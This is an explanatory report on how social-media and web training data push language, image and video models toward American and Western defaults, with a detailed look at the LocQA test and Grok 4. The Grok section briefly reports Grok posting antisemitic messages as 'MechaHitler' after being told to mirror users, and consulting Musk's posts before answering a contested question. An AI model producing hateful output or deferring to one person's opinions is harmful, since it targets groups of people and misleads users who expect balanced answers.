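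In some tests, the algorithm mattered more than the text. When trained on Wikipedia, GloVe gave effects of 1.2 to 1.4 for the European American and African American names, but CBOW and fastText gave small negative effects that were not statistically significant. Researchers who compare a model trained on tweets with one trained on Wikipedia using a different algorithm could therefore mistake the effect of the algorithm for that of the platform.

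The results are evidence against the simple view that training on Twitter makes models prejudiced and training on edited text keeps them neutral. They have little bearing on geocentric output because the tests use American names and don't cover countries.

### Changing each group's share of the training data

An experiment can vary population skew directly by changing how much of the data each group supplies. In October 2026, Liu, Xu and colleagues did this in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, using answers to American survey questions instead of social-media posts. They compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people who had no education beyond high school, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else.

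For each pair of groups, they chose questions on which the two majorities gave opposing answers. They set aside half the questions for testing and wrote 25 reworded versions of each of the rest, which produced 1,300 to 2,500 training examples per pair. They then made 11 mixtures of answers, lowering the first group's share from 100 per cent to zero in steps of 10 points, and trained three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on each mixture.

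The measure of whose opinions a model adopted is

agreement = answers matching group 1 / (answers matching group 1 + answers matching group 2)

If 70 per cent of the examples are Democratic and the model's agreement with Democrats is 85 per cent, it has amplified the imbalance by 15 percentage points. The published scores are averages over the eight uneven mixtures that contained answers from both groups. A model that always sided with the majority would score 25 on that average.

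The researchers compared five combinations of three training methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitates example answers. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns to prefer one of two answers. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), it writes several answers and training reinforces those with above-average rewards. The table shows the published amplification scores, averaged over the three models and three pairs of groups.

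| Training | Reworded training questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, then GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, DPO, then GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, GRPO, then DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |

The models exaggerated the majority in 44 of the 45 combinations of model, groups and method when the questions covered subjects they had seen in training. On new questions, they still moved toward the larger group, but by less than its share of the data.

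As in the emergency-number example, some of the exaggeration arises because Liu and colleagues counted only each model's most likely answer. When they used the full probabilities instead, it shrank, especially after SFT alone, but didn't disappear. When the models learned to write out their reasoning before answering, agreement roughly matched the training mixture.

How easily a slant could be corrected afterwards depended on the training method. For a Llama model that already favoured one party, a second round of SFT with evenly split answers made it neutral. DPO with evenly split answers left most of the slant in place, and a strongly Democratic model needed a clear majority of Republican answers to become neutral. Some models that went through all three methods didn't reach neutrality with any final mixture.

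A model can also pick up a slant from another model's answers, without seeing the original social-media data. The researchers had slanted models answer 5,000 questions about mathematics, general knowledge or common sense, then trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models took on some of the slant, although none of the questions were matters of opinion.

These experiments tested only American demographic groups. They make it plausible that post-training could strengthen the US default, but testing that would require varying the countries in the data.

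### Political content in real training data

The mixtures in that experiment were artificial. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined the data that developers actually used for three open models: Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They sampled about 145,000 to 474,000 documents from each of six datasets and used language models to classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

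Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all six datasets. The ratio ranged from 1.7 to 2.6 to one in the pretraining data, and was 4.5 and 6.3 to one in the two post-training datasets. On average, only 5.4 per cent of the pretraining documents and 2.5 per cent of the post-training ones had a clear leaning. The classifier missed more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in tests, so the true imbalance may be larger.

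The team also measured where the documents stood on eight issues, including migration, welfare and the environment:

stance = (documents in favour − documents against) / (documents in favour + documents against)

Training data with 300 documents in favour of a larger welfare state and 100 against has a stance of 0.5 on that issue. The team measured the models' own stances using 239 statements from websites that help voters in seven European countries choose a party. The models' stances had an average correlation of 0.88 with those of their training data. For Olmo 3, the correlation was already about 0.91 before post-training and 0.96 after SFT. For Pythia, it was 0.66 and not statistically significant.

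Ceron and colleagues stress that these correlations don't establish cause. The evidence is weaker still because each correlation rests on just eight issues and the four pretraining datasets are very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96 with one another. If a model's stances correlate at 0.91 with its own pretraining data, they must also correlate at 0.75 or more with any dataset that correlates at 0.96 with that data, even one the model wasn't trained on.

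## Image models trained on Flickr and Instagram

Developers have trained image models on billions of pictures that people have posted. Some of these models name what a photograph shows, and others generate a picture from a description. Both learn what the things words describe look like from the pictures posted with those words, so they can pick up a geographical skew in several ways.

If a model learns from 1,000 photographs labelled "soap" and 900 of them come from Europe and North America, most will show pump bottles or wrapped bars, and few will show the plain blocks that some families in Nepal use. Adding photographs from Nepal would help only if they showed soap rather than, say, mountains. A developer who searches for the English word "soap" will also miss any photographs captioned only in Nepali.

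### Where Flickr's pictures come from

The photo-sharing site Flickr has supplied many research datasets, partly because its users can tag their pictures, attach coordinates and choose a licence that allows reuse. In 2014 Yahoo, which then owned Flickr, released YFCC100M, a collection of about 100 million Flickr photographs and videos with such licences. Google's Open Images, released in 2016, lists the web addresses of about 9 million Flickr pictures.

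Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017), in *No Classification without Representation*, identified the country of about 2 million Open Images pictures. The United States supplied 32 per cent, and six countries in North America and Europe together supplied 60 per cent. India supplied 2 per cent and China 1 per cent. Relative to share of world population, the representation ratio is about 7.5 for the United States and 0.11 for India. Both are further from 1 than the ratios for geotagged tweets in 2022 (4.8 and 0.22), although the located pictures may not be typical of the rest.

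ImageNet, the standard dataset for training image classifiers, had an even larger American share, about 45 per cent of the pictures whose location the team could identify. Researchers often compare models trained on social media with models trained on ImageNet, but the two sources overlap. *Flickr Africa* (Naggita, LaChance and Xiang, 2023) reports that ImageNet's creators found their pictures through search engines and on Flickr.

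As with tweets, someone who posts a picture may only be visiting the area. Naggita and colleagues cite a study that used photographers' profiles to judge whether YFCC100M pictures from the United States were taken by locals. Only 40.7 per cent of the pictures checked came from locals, but the check had a recall of 31.1 per cent, so the true share is uncertain.

### Wedding pictures from different countries

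Shankar and colleagues tested what this skew does to a model by asking online workers in Hyderabad, India, to find pictures on the web that matched certain labels and showed a community the workers identified with. The workers found this difficult for some labels because the labels were American, such as "infielder" (a baseball position) and "Captain America".

The team ran the pictures through two public classifiers of the same design, one trained on ImageNet and one on Open Images. Both assigned the "bridegroom" label a much lower probability for the Hyderabad bridegrooms than for those in their standard test sets. The ImageNet classifier tended to misclassify them as chain mail, a kind of armour. In every case the team examined, the part of the picture that most influenced the classifier was the face, not the embroidered clothing.

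Part of the drop may be unrelated to India, because the standard test pictures came from the same collections as the training pictures, and classifiers usually do worse on pictures from anywhere else. A second test mostly avoids this problem by comparing web pictures from different countries. The Open Images classifier gave consistently high probabilities to pictures of bridegrooms from the United States, but its probabilities for those from Ethiopia and Pakistan varied widely. The true difference may be larger, because the team found these pictures with another image classifier, which excluded any bridegrooms it failed to recognise. The paper presents the differences as graphs and gives no accuracy figures.

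### Who photographs Africa

Naggita and colleagues searched Flickr for the names of 54 African countries and, for comparison, four European countries with populations similar to those of four African ones. They collected pictures from 2004 to 2022 and analysed 1.5 million that were geotagged. For a sample of 2,000 pictures per country, they compared the geotag with the home location in the photographer's profile. The table shows three of the four pairs of countries. Its last column is calculated from the paper's ratios of foreigners' to locals' pictures.

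| Country | Population (millions) | Geotagged pictures | Foreigners' share of the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 8.8 | 129,518 | 41% |
| Sierra Leone | 8.3 | 7,303 | 73% |
| Finland | 5.6 | 119,901 | 34% |
| Central African Republic | 5.6 | 2,954 | 79% |
| Cyprus | 0.9 | 77,826 | 34% |
| Djibouti | 1.0 | 5,179 | 81% |

South Africa had 128,294 geotagged pictures, the most of any African country but slightly fewer than Switzerland, which has about a seventh of South Africa's population.

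Some of the gap comes from geotagging. Switzerland had 18 times as many geotagged pictures as Sierra Leone but only 10 times as many pictures in total. But the totals for Slovenia and Cyprus differ by just 80 pictures out of more than 371,000, which may mean that the searches hit a limit on the number of results. If so, the real gap between Europe and Africa is wider.

The contrast between foreign and local photographers is also weaker than it appears in the samples. The Swiss sample came mainly from 2004 to 2006. In the full collection, foreigners supplied about 58 per cent of the Swiss pictures and 81 per cent of those from Sierra Leone. Profiles are an imperfect guide to who is local, since an emigrant who takes pictures while visiting family counts as a foreigner.

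Because the researchers suspected that foreigners took more of the African pictures, they counted how many pictures showed nature. According to online workers' descriptions, about 64 per cent of the African pictures and 63 per cent of the European ones showed nature, and about 90 per cent of both showed public places. But if 10 per cent of each country's geotagged pictures show private places, a model can learn what a home looks like from about 13,000 pictures from Switzerland and about 700 from Sierra Leone.

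Searching by country name also returns pictures from other countries. Only 5 per cent of the geotagged results for "Chad" came from Chad, while 55 per cent came from the United States, where Chad is a common first name. About 80 per cent of all the pictures had Flickr's default licence, "All Rights Reserved". Datasets limited to reusable pictures, such as YFCC100M and Open Images, therefore have even less African material to draw on.

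### The Dollar Street test

Dollar Street, a photo collection from the Swedish foundation Gapminder, fills part of this gap. Gapminder's photographers visited homes around the world and took pictures of the same everyday things, such as soap, beds and toothbrushes. They also recorded each household's monthly income, adjusted for local prices.

In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) tested six object-recognition systems on pictures of 117 kinds of object from 264 homes in 54 countries. Five were commercial services, including those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and the sixth was a model trained on public data. Each system gave its five best guesses for each picture, and human judges decided whether any of them matched the label.

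Average accuracy was about 10 per cent lower for homes with incomes below $50 a month than for those above $3,500. It was 15 to 20 percentage points higher for the United States than for Somalia or Burkina Faso. Guesses for a picture of soap from a Nepalese home included "cheese", "bread" and "burger", while those for soap in a British home included "sink", "toiletry" and "soap dispenser".

DeVries and colleagues suggest two plausible causes. Public image datasets contain few pictures from Africa, India, China and Southeast Asia, and their creators mostly used English words to search for pictures. Flickr searches for "wedding" in English and in Hindi returned visibly different pictures. The companies didn't disclose their training data, so the test can't show how much Flickr or any other social-media source contributed.

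The test's labels may also exaggerate the gap, because some name an object's use rather than the object itself. Pots and pans that a poor household uses to keep food cool appear under "refrigerators", so a system that answers "pot" is marked wrong even though it recognised the object. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) relabels the collection to separate each object's name from its function, so a straw mat filed under "bed" gets both its own name and the description "object used for sleeping". All the judges in the 2019 test lived in the United States, which could have influenced their decisions in borderline cases.

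Scores for individual countries can also be imprecise when they are based on few pictures. According to *Bridging the Digital Divide* (2023), a later release has 38,479 pictures from 63 countries, including 4,704 from India but only 45 from Canada.

### Training on hashtags

Flickr datasets are small next to those from Instagram. In *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining* (2018), Mahajan, Girshick and other Facebook researchers trained models on up to 3.5 billion public Instagram pictures, with users' hashtags as labels. They chose a list of hashtags, then downloaded pictures that had at least one of them. They merged hashtags with the same meaning, such as #brownbear and #ursusarctos, and discarded any hashtags that weren't on the list.

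The model gives every hashtag on the list a probability, and training lowers

loss = −(1/k) · Σ ln p(h)

where the sum runs over the picture's k hashtags. If a picture has the hashtags #wedding and #cake, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, the loss is 1.61. It would fall to 0.69, the lowest possible value, if the model gave each of them 0.5. As with text, the procedure rewards whatever people wrote most often about pictures of that kind.

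After further training on ImageNet, the best of these models named the right category for 85.4 per cent of ImageNet test pictures, compared with 79.8 per cent for a model trained on ImageNet alone. Hashtags are often wrong or irrelevant, but accuracy fell by only about 2 per cent when Mahajan and colleagues replaced a quarter of them with random ones. A consistent geographical slant doesn't cancel out over a billion pictures the way random mistakes largely do.

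The longest list had about 17,000 hashtags, all matching nouns in WordNet, a database of English words. A picture tagged only #shaadi, a Hindi word for a wedding, was presumably left out of the training data. Mahajan and colleagues also sampled a smaller share of the pictures with very common hashtags, which raised accuracy by 5 to 6 per cent. One way to do this is to weight each hashtag by one over the square root of its frequency, so that a hashtag with 100 times as many pictures as another supplies only 10 times as many. This increases the share of pictures with rare hashtags, but not necessarily the share from rarely pictured places, because a wedding in Lahore and a wedding in Dallas can both have the hashtag #wedding.

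Singh, Gustafson and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Weakly Supervised Pre-Training of Visual Perception Models*, repeated the approach with 3.6 billion pictures. They took their vocabulary of hashtags from posts by American users, then collected pictures with those hashtags from nearly all countries.

The model recognised 48 per cent of the Dollar Street pictures, with higher accuracy in the United States and Europe than in most other countries. Accuracy varied much less on an in-house collection of millions of pictures, ranging from 65 to 70 per cent across 15 countries. The paper also gives an average of 63.3 per cent for the whole collection, which doesn't fit that range. Dollar Street deliberately includes very poor homes, whose owners probably post few pictures online, so the in-house collection may have left out the hardest cases.

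Similar averages can also hide large differences between categories. For each pair of countries, Singh and colleagues counted the categories in which accuracy in one country was less than 80 per cent of accuracy in the other. For some pairs, these made up as much as 35 per cent of categories. The model did worst in Egypt and Nigeria. Singh and colleagues attribute poorer results in countries that don't speak English to the use of English hashtags. That may explain the results in Egypt, but English is Nigeria's official language, so something else must matter there, perhaps the number of Nigerian pictures or what they show.

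### SEER and the gap between rich and poor homes

A developer can avoid the problem of English labels by training without labels. In *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images*, Goyal, Duval and colleagues (2022) did this with SEER, a family of Meta models trained on a billion random public Instagram pictures. A sample of 10 million of these pictures included some from 192 countries.

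The training software makes two altered versions of each picture, for instance by cropping it differently. SEER sorts each version into a mixture of 16,000 groups, which it develops during training, and learns to predict the grouping of one version from the other. Pictures that look alike end up with similar internal representations, but this training gives the model no names for what they show. To add names, the researchers fine-tuned SEER on 127,000 labelled ImageNet pictures covering 108 concepts, then tested it on 16,073 Dollar Street pictures from 289 homes.

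The table gives the percentage of pictures for which the right answer was among the model's top five guesses. The first two models have the same design and number of parameters, about 645 million.

| Model | High income | Medium income | Low income | Europe | Americas | Asia | Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet | 77.9 | 67.2 | 48.3 | 76.2 | 70.7 | 65.3 | 54.2 |
| SEER | 86.0 | 77.8 | 59.5 | 84.6 | 79.5 | 75.9 | 66.0 |
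| SEER, 10 billion parameters | 86.6 | 78.5 | 59.7 | 85.6 | 81.1 | 76.3 | 65.9 |

SEER did better everywhere, but Goyal and colleagues stress that accuracy rose more for low-income homes (23 per cent) than for high-income ones (10 per cent). They suggest that Instagram's geographical diversity is the reason.

SEER narrowed the gaps in percentage points, from 29.6 to 26.5 between high- and low-income homes and from 22.0 to 18.6 between Europe and Africa. But it eliminated 37 per cent of the errors for high-income homes and only 22 per cent for low-income ones, so the relative gap between them widened. The ImageNet model was wrong 2.3 times as often in poor homes as in rich ones, and SEER was wrong 2.9 times as often. The version of SEER with 10 billion parameters had slightly wider gaps in percentage points than the smaller one.

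It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from Instagram. SEER was trained on roughly 800 times as many pictures as the ImageNet model, and by a different method. The researchers included a model trained on ImageNet by SEER's method when they tested gender recognition, but they report no such comparison for Dollar Street. *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* (Goyal, Romero-Soriano and colleagues, 2022), which sets out the test procedure, also reports smaller differences between groups for a model trained without labels on internet pictures, and the same uncertainty applies to that result.

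SEER did best in Europe, even though the researchers left out pictures from the European Union to comply with privacy law. This suggests that a model's accuracy in a region doesn't depend only on the region's share of the pictures. Household goods in rich countries may look so similar that a model can learn to recognise a German refrigerator from American pictures. The ImageNet pictures in the last stage of training probably helped too, since they taught SEER what each named object looks like.

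Meta trained a later model, DINOv2, on a selected set of pictures. *DINOv2* (2023) describes the model as slightly fairer than SEER on Dollar Street, but reports that its performance was 25.7 per cent lower in Africa than in Europe. The drop for the largest SEER model was smaller, at 23 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that DINOv2 is fairer.

For its successor, the developers went back to using Instagram pictures. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a pool of about 17 billion public Instagram pictures. The developers sorted these into groups of similar pictures and selected 1.7 billion by drawing more evenly from the groups. They added pictures similar to those in existing datasets, as well as ImageNet itself. In a short trial, a model trained on this mixture scored 87.0 per cent on a test of plant and animal species, compared with 70.1 per cent for one trained on the unselected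 pool.

The method balances types of pictures, so it balances countries only indirectly. A picture of a clay stove in a Kenyan kitchen would get more weight if pictures of such stoves formed their own group. But the method would probably group a picture of a Kenyan television with pictures of all other televisions, so the country it came from wouldn't affect its weight.

### Image and video generators

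An image generator has to give an object a specific appearance even when the prompt doesn't describe one. In 2023, Basu, Babu and Pruthi tested two early generators, DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion. They requested pictures of ordinary things, such as a house, without naming a country, then asked 540 people in 27 countries how well the pictures reflected their surroundings. The pictures matched the United States best, followed by India, and rarely matched the other countries. Adding a country's name raised the average rating by 1.44 points on a 5-point scale for DALL·E 2 and 0.75 for Stable Diffusion, but many countries' ratings remained low.

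Naming a place in a prompt can also produce a stereotype. *DIG In* (2023) compared generated images with real photographs from different regions. Adding the region to the prompt improved the results for Africa when the real photographs came from Dollar Street. The paper attributes this to Dollar Street's focus on poor and remote homes. If that is right, the generated images scored well because they, too, showed Africa as poor and remote.

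*Are Video Generation Models Geographically Fair?* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) tested Sora 2, a video generator that OpenAI released in September 2025, by using it to make four-second videos of 500 tourist attractions. People then compared frames from each video with a real photograph and scored the resemblance from 0 to 5.

| Region | Attractions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Americas | 67 | 3.62 |
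| Oceania | 5 | 3.60 |
| Europe | 249 | 3.02 |
| Africa | 8 | 3.00 |
| Asia | 52 | 2.93 |

Liu and Zhang conclude that Sora 2's visual knowledge is relatively uniform across regions. Popular attractions, measured by Wikipedia page views, scored only a little better than obscure ones (a correlation of 0.23). The scores don't show a general Western advantage, since Europe did about as well as Asia and Africa.

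"Uniform" is too strong a word. The researchers treated two regions as equivalent if they were confident that their scores differed by less than one point. The Americas scored 0.69 points higher than Asia (95 per cent confidence interval 0.38 to 0.99), which only just meets that standard. That difference is substantial, because the standard deviation within each region was less than one point. Eight attractions are also far too few to judge a continent as large as Africa.

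The requests also made the task easier. A language model had described the building, setting and camera angle in each real photograph in several sentences. Sora 2 received this description, so it could get much of a building right by following instructions, even if it could not have reproduced the building from its name alone. In a trial with 50 attractions, this time judged by an AI model, detailed requests scored 3.78 and one-sentence requests 3.49. The difference is modest, but the trial was too small to show whether it was larger in some regions.

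Tourist attractions are also an easy subject for image models, because visitors photograph them constantly, even in countries where few residents post pictures. A generator could draw every famous mosque and temple correctly and still show an American kitchen whenever someone asks for a kitchen. Basu, Babu and Pruthi tested for this kind of default, but both generators they used are long out of date.

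None of these tests can trace a generator's pictures back to social media. Stable Diffusion learned from captioned pictures across the web, and OpenAI didn't publish the training data for DALL·E 2. Liu and Zhang didn't know how many pictures of each attraction were in Sora 2's training data, so they used Wikipedia views as a substitute. Meta's Muse Image would be a better subject, since Meta lists public Instagram and Facebook posts among the model's training data. Researchers could repeatedly ask it for pictures of a wedding, a house or a bar of soap without naming a country, and have people around the world judge the results.

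## Grok and the American default in current chatbots

Researchers can test a chatbot for a default country by asking a question without naming a place and checking which country's answer the chatbot gives. Of the 32 language models Mor-Lan and colleagues tested this way, Grok 4 gave the American answer most often. Grok is also the chatbot most closely tied to Twitter, since Elon Musk controls both, but there is little evidence that American posts made it more likely to give American answers.

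### How posts from X reach Grok

Posts can influence Grok through its training, through live searches of X and through the instructions its developer gives it.

X has had permission to train Grok on posts since at least July 2024, when it switched on a setting that covered all users' posts and their conversations with the chatbot. Users could turn the setting off on the website but not in the app, according to MacRumors' *X Training Grok AI On Tweets Without Notifying Users* (2024). The setting doesn't show how many posts were used to train any version of Grok.

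Grok's developer, xAI, disclosed almost nothing about the training data for Grok 3 and Grok 4, the versions that Mor-Lan and colleagues tested. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, part of an index that grades AI developers on openness, gave the company no points on any of 20 questions about data, including the mix of languages and sources. An article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, also lists Grok 4's training datasets as undisclosed. xAI's 2026 model card for a later version, Grok 4.20, mentions only public data, third-party data and data the company produced itself.

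xAI has argued that it shouldn't have to reveal more. In its lawsuit against California's disclosure law, it called training datasets trade secrets whose value depends on their not being public, as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports. The case had reached an appeals court by mid-2026, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*.

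Maynard notes in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* that the company published its first summary under the EU's rules in July 2026, covering Grok 4.5. The company listed "social media posts" without naming a platform, but added that it doesn't train on the X data of users who have opted out. In the August version, the company, now called SpacexAI, names X posts as pretraining data and gives X as an example of the sites that may have supplied the most crawled content. On language, it says only that the data is multilingual with "strong English coverage".

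Neither version gives X's share of the training text, which totals more than 10 trillion tokens. The complete day of tweets from 2022 contained about 185 million that weren't retweets. If each averaged 20 tokens, a year at that rate would come to roughly 1.3 trillion tokens. Several years of posts could therefore make up a large part of Grok's training text, or almost none of it if the company filters them heavily.

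With live search, Grok can also use posts it was never trained on. xAI's *Privacy Policy* lists the public X posts that the service collects, along with their views, likes and similar figures, separately from the public web data used for training. In July 2025 the AI researcher Simon Willison found that Grok sometimes looked up Musk's own posts before answering a controversial question. When asked whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine, it searched X for what Musk had written about it, according to Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon's Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025). Grok was consulting a single account, so the skew in X's user population does not explain this behaviour.

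Instructions can also make Grok write like X users. The same month, Grok posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed outdated instructions that told Grok to mimic the tone and context of users' posts, which it said had led Grok to mirror them too closely. A developer can change such instructions without retraining the model, so Grok's posts on X are weak evidence about its training data.

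### How LocQA measures the American default

Mor-Lan and colleagues avoided most of these complications by giving each model only a question, with no instructions or examples. They don't mention giving any model a search tool, so Grok 4's answers probably came from its training.

LocQA, a test that appeared in April 2026, has 44 questions on topics such as public holidays, driving licences, electric plugs and the longest word in the dictionary. Bilingual annotators translated them into 12 languages and found the answers for 49 locales. A locale is a country or region with its own answer to a question, and LocQA counts a country once for each of its languages. Spanish has 20 locales, English and French have seven each, and Hebrew, Hindi, Italian and Japanese have one each.

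The US default is a model's tendency to give the American answer more often than the question and its language warrant. LocQA measures it as

US default = observed frequency of the American answer − expected frequency

The observed frequency is the share of questions for which the model's response includes the American answer. The expected frequency allows for coincidences by averaging, over all 44 questions, the share of the language's locales where the American answer is also correct. The researchers calculated the difference between the two for each of the 11 languages other than English and averaged the results.

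For the question "What is my international telephone country code?" in French, the American answer, +1, is correct in only one of the seven French-speaking locales: it is right for Canada but not for Belgium, the Democratic Republic of Congo, France, Haiti, Mali or Switzerland. The expected frequency is therefore 1/7, or 0.14. If a model answers "+33 for France, +1 for the United States", the observed frequency is 1 and the question adds 0.86 to the total. If it answers only "+33", the question subtracts 0.14.

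The models included the American answer in 50 per cent of their responses on average, compared with an expected 26 per cent, which gives a US default of 0.24. This score ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4. The expected frequency is the same for every model, so Grok 4 must have included the American answer in about 68 per cent of its responses.

Mor-Lan and colleagues sorted the American answers into five types:

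| Type | What the response does | Example | Average share of responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | Gives the American answer instead of a local one | The date of the American constitution, in French | 6.5% |
| Intrusion | Adds the American answer to a correct local one | The American dialling code alongside the Korean one | 17.5% |
| Selection | Chooses the answer that matches the American one when several are valid | "911" for a question in Spanish | 8.7% |
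| Framing | Explains the local answer by comparison with the United States | A comparison with English in an answer about Spanish verbs | 1.4% |
| Valid overlap | Gives a correct local answer that is also the American one | A drinking age of 21 in Indonesia | About 16% |

The last figure is the 50 per cent minus the other four figures. Intrusion is the most common type, and complete replacement of the local answer is fairly uncommon. A Korean user who gets three dialling codes can still find the right one, but a French user who gets only the date of the American constitution can't find the French date.

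The default also depends on the subject. It averaged 0.30 for questions about the state and the country, such as the currency or the emergency number, but only 0.07 for leisure and culture and 0.05 for law.

The formula can give a high score to a model that doesn't favour the United States. A model that listed the correct dialling code for every French-speaking locale would include Canada's +1, which is also the US code, and so would score 0.86 on that question. The problem is worse in Spanish because the United States is one of the 20 Spanish-speaking locales, so a complete answer to nearly any question in Spanish counts as giving the American answer. This can't happen in the four languages with a single locale, so separate scores for those languages would be a cleaner test.

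### Locales that share a language

The US default leaves out questions in English, but a second formula covers them. It compares how often each locale's answers appear in a model's responses with how often they appear in the dataset:

regional bias = (locale's share of the matches in the responses) / (locale's share of the matches in the dataset)

Portuguese has two locales, Brazil and Portugal. Suppose a model's responses match Brazil's answer on 36 questions and Portugal's on 24, with some matching both. Brazil then has 60 per cent of the matches and Portugal 40 per cent, while each has half of the Portuguese answers in the dataset. Brazil's regional bias is 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and Portugal's is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8.

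In English, the models over-represented the United States and under-represented South Africa, New Zealand and Australia. In French, they favoured France over Haiti, Congo and Mali. In Spanish, they again over-represented the United States, along with Spain, Mexico and Argentina, and under-represented Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador.

Locales with more speakers generally did better, but with diminishing returns. A locale with ten times as many speakers as another had a regional bias about 0.19 higher on average. The logarithm of population explained 41 per cent of the variation between locales, so much of it must have other causes.

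Naming the locale in the question didn't remove every American answer. Mor-Lan and colleagues repeated the test with prompts such as "Locale: Mexico. What is the currency?" and found that more accurate models tended to give the American answer in a larger share of their errors (a correlation of 0.49). They take this as a sign that the default persists as models improve. However, a more accurate model can still give fewer wrong American answers because it makes fewer errors overall. For example, if a model gets 30 per cent of the questions wrong and a tenth of its errors are American, it gives 3 wrong American answers per 100 questions. If a better model gets 5 per cent wrong and a fifth of its errors are American, it gives 1.

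### Does X explain Grok 4's score?

LocQA shows that Grok 4 has a strong US default, but several things other than X could have caused it.

One possible explanation is post-training, which in open models raised both the US default and the number of answers per question. It also tended to reduce the regional bias, possibly because a longer list leaves room for smaller countries as well as the United States. Grok 4 may have learned to give longer lists than other chatbots. The paper counts answers per question only for open models with a base version, so we can't check this for Grok.

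The score also depends on how often a model gives a definite answer. On average, the judging program found neither a valid local answer nor the American one in 18 per cent of responses, for example because the model refused or replied vaguely. This share ranged from 5 to 51 per cent across models. Two models could therefore include the American answer in 55 per cent of the responses that contain a recognised answer and still score differently. A model that gives a recognised answer 95 per cent of the time would have a US default of 0.95 × 0.55 − 0.26, or 0.26, while one that does so 49 per cent of the time would have a US default of 0.01.

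Models' US-default scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the share of their responses that contained a recognised answer. When the researchers excluded responses without one, the ranking of models stayed similar but not identical (a rank correlation of 0.81). Falcon 3's score near zero could therefore reflect vague or wrong answers as much as a balanced treatment of the world.

Size could also contribute, since larger models had a higher US default than smaller ones, both before and after instruction tuning. The Falcon 3 model in the test has 10 billion parameters, while Grok 4 has 1.7 trillion, according to DeepLearning.AI's article. Language may also matter, because the US default is measured only on questions in languages other than English, and Microsoft's model catalogue lists English as Grok 4's only supported language. Grok 4 can answer in other languages, but xAI may have put less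 work into them.

More posts from X might not raise the score. Only about a fifth of geotagged tweets in 2022 came from the United States. People who post in Japanese about an emergency will usually mention Japanese emergency numbers, and training Grok on many such posts could make its answers in Japanese less American.

Chance probably explains little of the 18-point gap between Grok 4 and the average. Grok 4 answered the same 44 questions in each of 11 languages, for a total of 484. If the answers were independent, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points, but the true margin is wider because the questions repeat. It may be wide enough to change which model comes first.

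Mor-Lan and colleagues also tested Grok 3, though its score appears only in a chart. Any difference between Grok 3 and Grok 4 would be hard to interpret, because xAI disclosed the training data for neither and changed more than the data. For example, it trained Grok 4, but not Grok 3, to use tools such as web search.

There seems to be no published LocQA score for any version after Grok 4. The newest version, Grok 4.7, came out in September 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*). Anyone can run the test on it, because the questions are public. Running it with and without live search would show how much search changes the answers. But to isolate the effect of training on X posts, SpaceX would have to train two copies of a model, one with the posts and one without, as researchers have done with smaller models and partisan tweets.

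### American English in the training data

If social media were the main source of the American default, we might expect training data that includes social media posts to look more American than other data. Nayeem and Rafiei provide a rough check of this for language, though not for facts such as emergency numbers. They counted matched American and British forms and developed a broader measure, DiAlign, that also picks up differences in grammar and phrasing.

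DiAlign splits a text into phrases of two to five words and looks up how common each one is in American and in British books. For each phrase it calculates

evidence = |log₂(a / b)| × |a − b| / (a + b)

where a and b are the phrase's frequencies in American and British books. The evidence counts towards American English if a is larger and towards British English if b is larger. A phrase that is four times as common in American books provides 2 × 3/5, or 1.2. A phrase that is twice as common in British books provides 1 × 1/3, or 0.33. A text with just these two phrases would be 78 per cent American. Phrases that contain one of the matched forms get extra weight. On 1,500 passages from HuffPost and the BBC, the method identified the right variety 93 per cent of the time.

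The table shows the American percentage in six pretraining collections on each measure.

| Collection | Contents | Spelling | Vocabulary | DiAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book Corpus | Books | 86.8 | 75.0 | 79.9 |
| Wikipedia | Encyclopedia articles | 72.9 | 61.4 | 72.2 |
| C4 | Web pages | 75.1 | 67.0 | 73.7 |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | Web pages | 77.3 | 68.4 | 74.0 |
| RedPajama (sample) | Mixture that includes social media | 76.0 | 66.1 | 72.4 |
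| Dolma (sample) | Mixture that includes social media | 77.3 | 67.8 | 75.1 |

Books lean furthest towards American English on every measure. The two mixtures with social media are close to the collections of ordinary web pages, so there is no sign here that social media makes training data more American. This evidence is weak, however, because the mixtures also contain code, scientific papers and forums, and the table has no separate figures for social-media posts.

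Whether these figures show an over-representation of Americans depends on the reference population. The United States has about 83 per cent of the combined population of the United States and the United Kingdom, so by that standard American English is slightly under-represented in most of the collections. But British forms are also standard in much of the former British Empire, including India, Nigeria and Australia. Americans are a much smaller share of all English users, so by that standard American forms are clearly over-represented.

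All 21 post-training datasets favoured American forms, with shares ranging from 65 per cent in Databricks Dolly, a set of instructions and answers, to 90 per cent in a WizardLM dataset. The share was 76 per cent across the main instruction datasets, 84 per cent in the chat datasets and 81 per cent in the datasets that teach models which answers people prefer or which are safe. The last two kinds of data have the most direct influence on how a chatbot talks to its users. These figures fit the finding that post-training strengthens the US default, although a model that uses British spelling can still tell a British reader to dial 911, the US emergency number.

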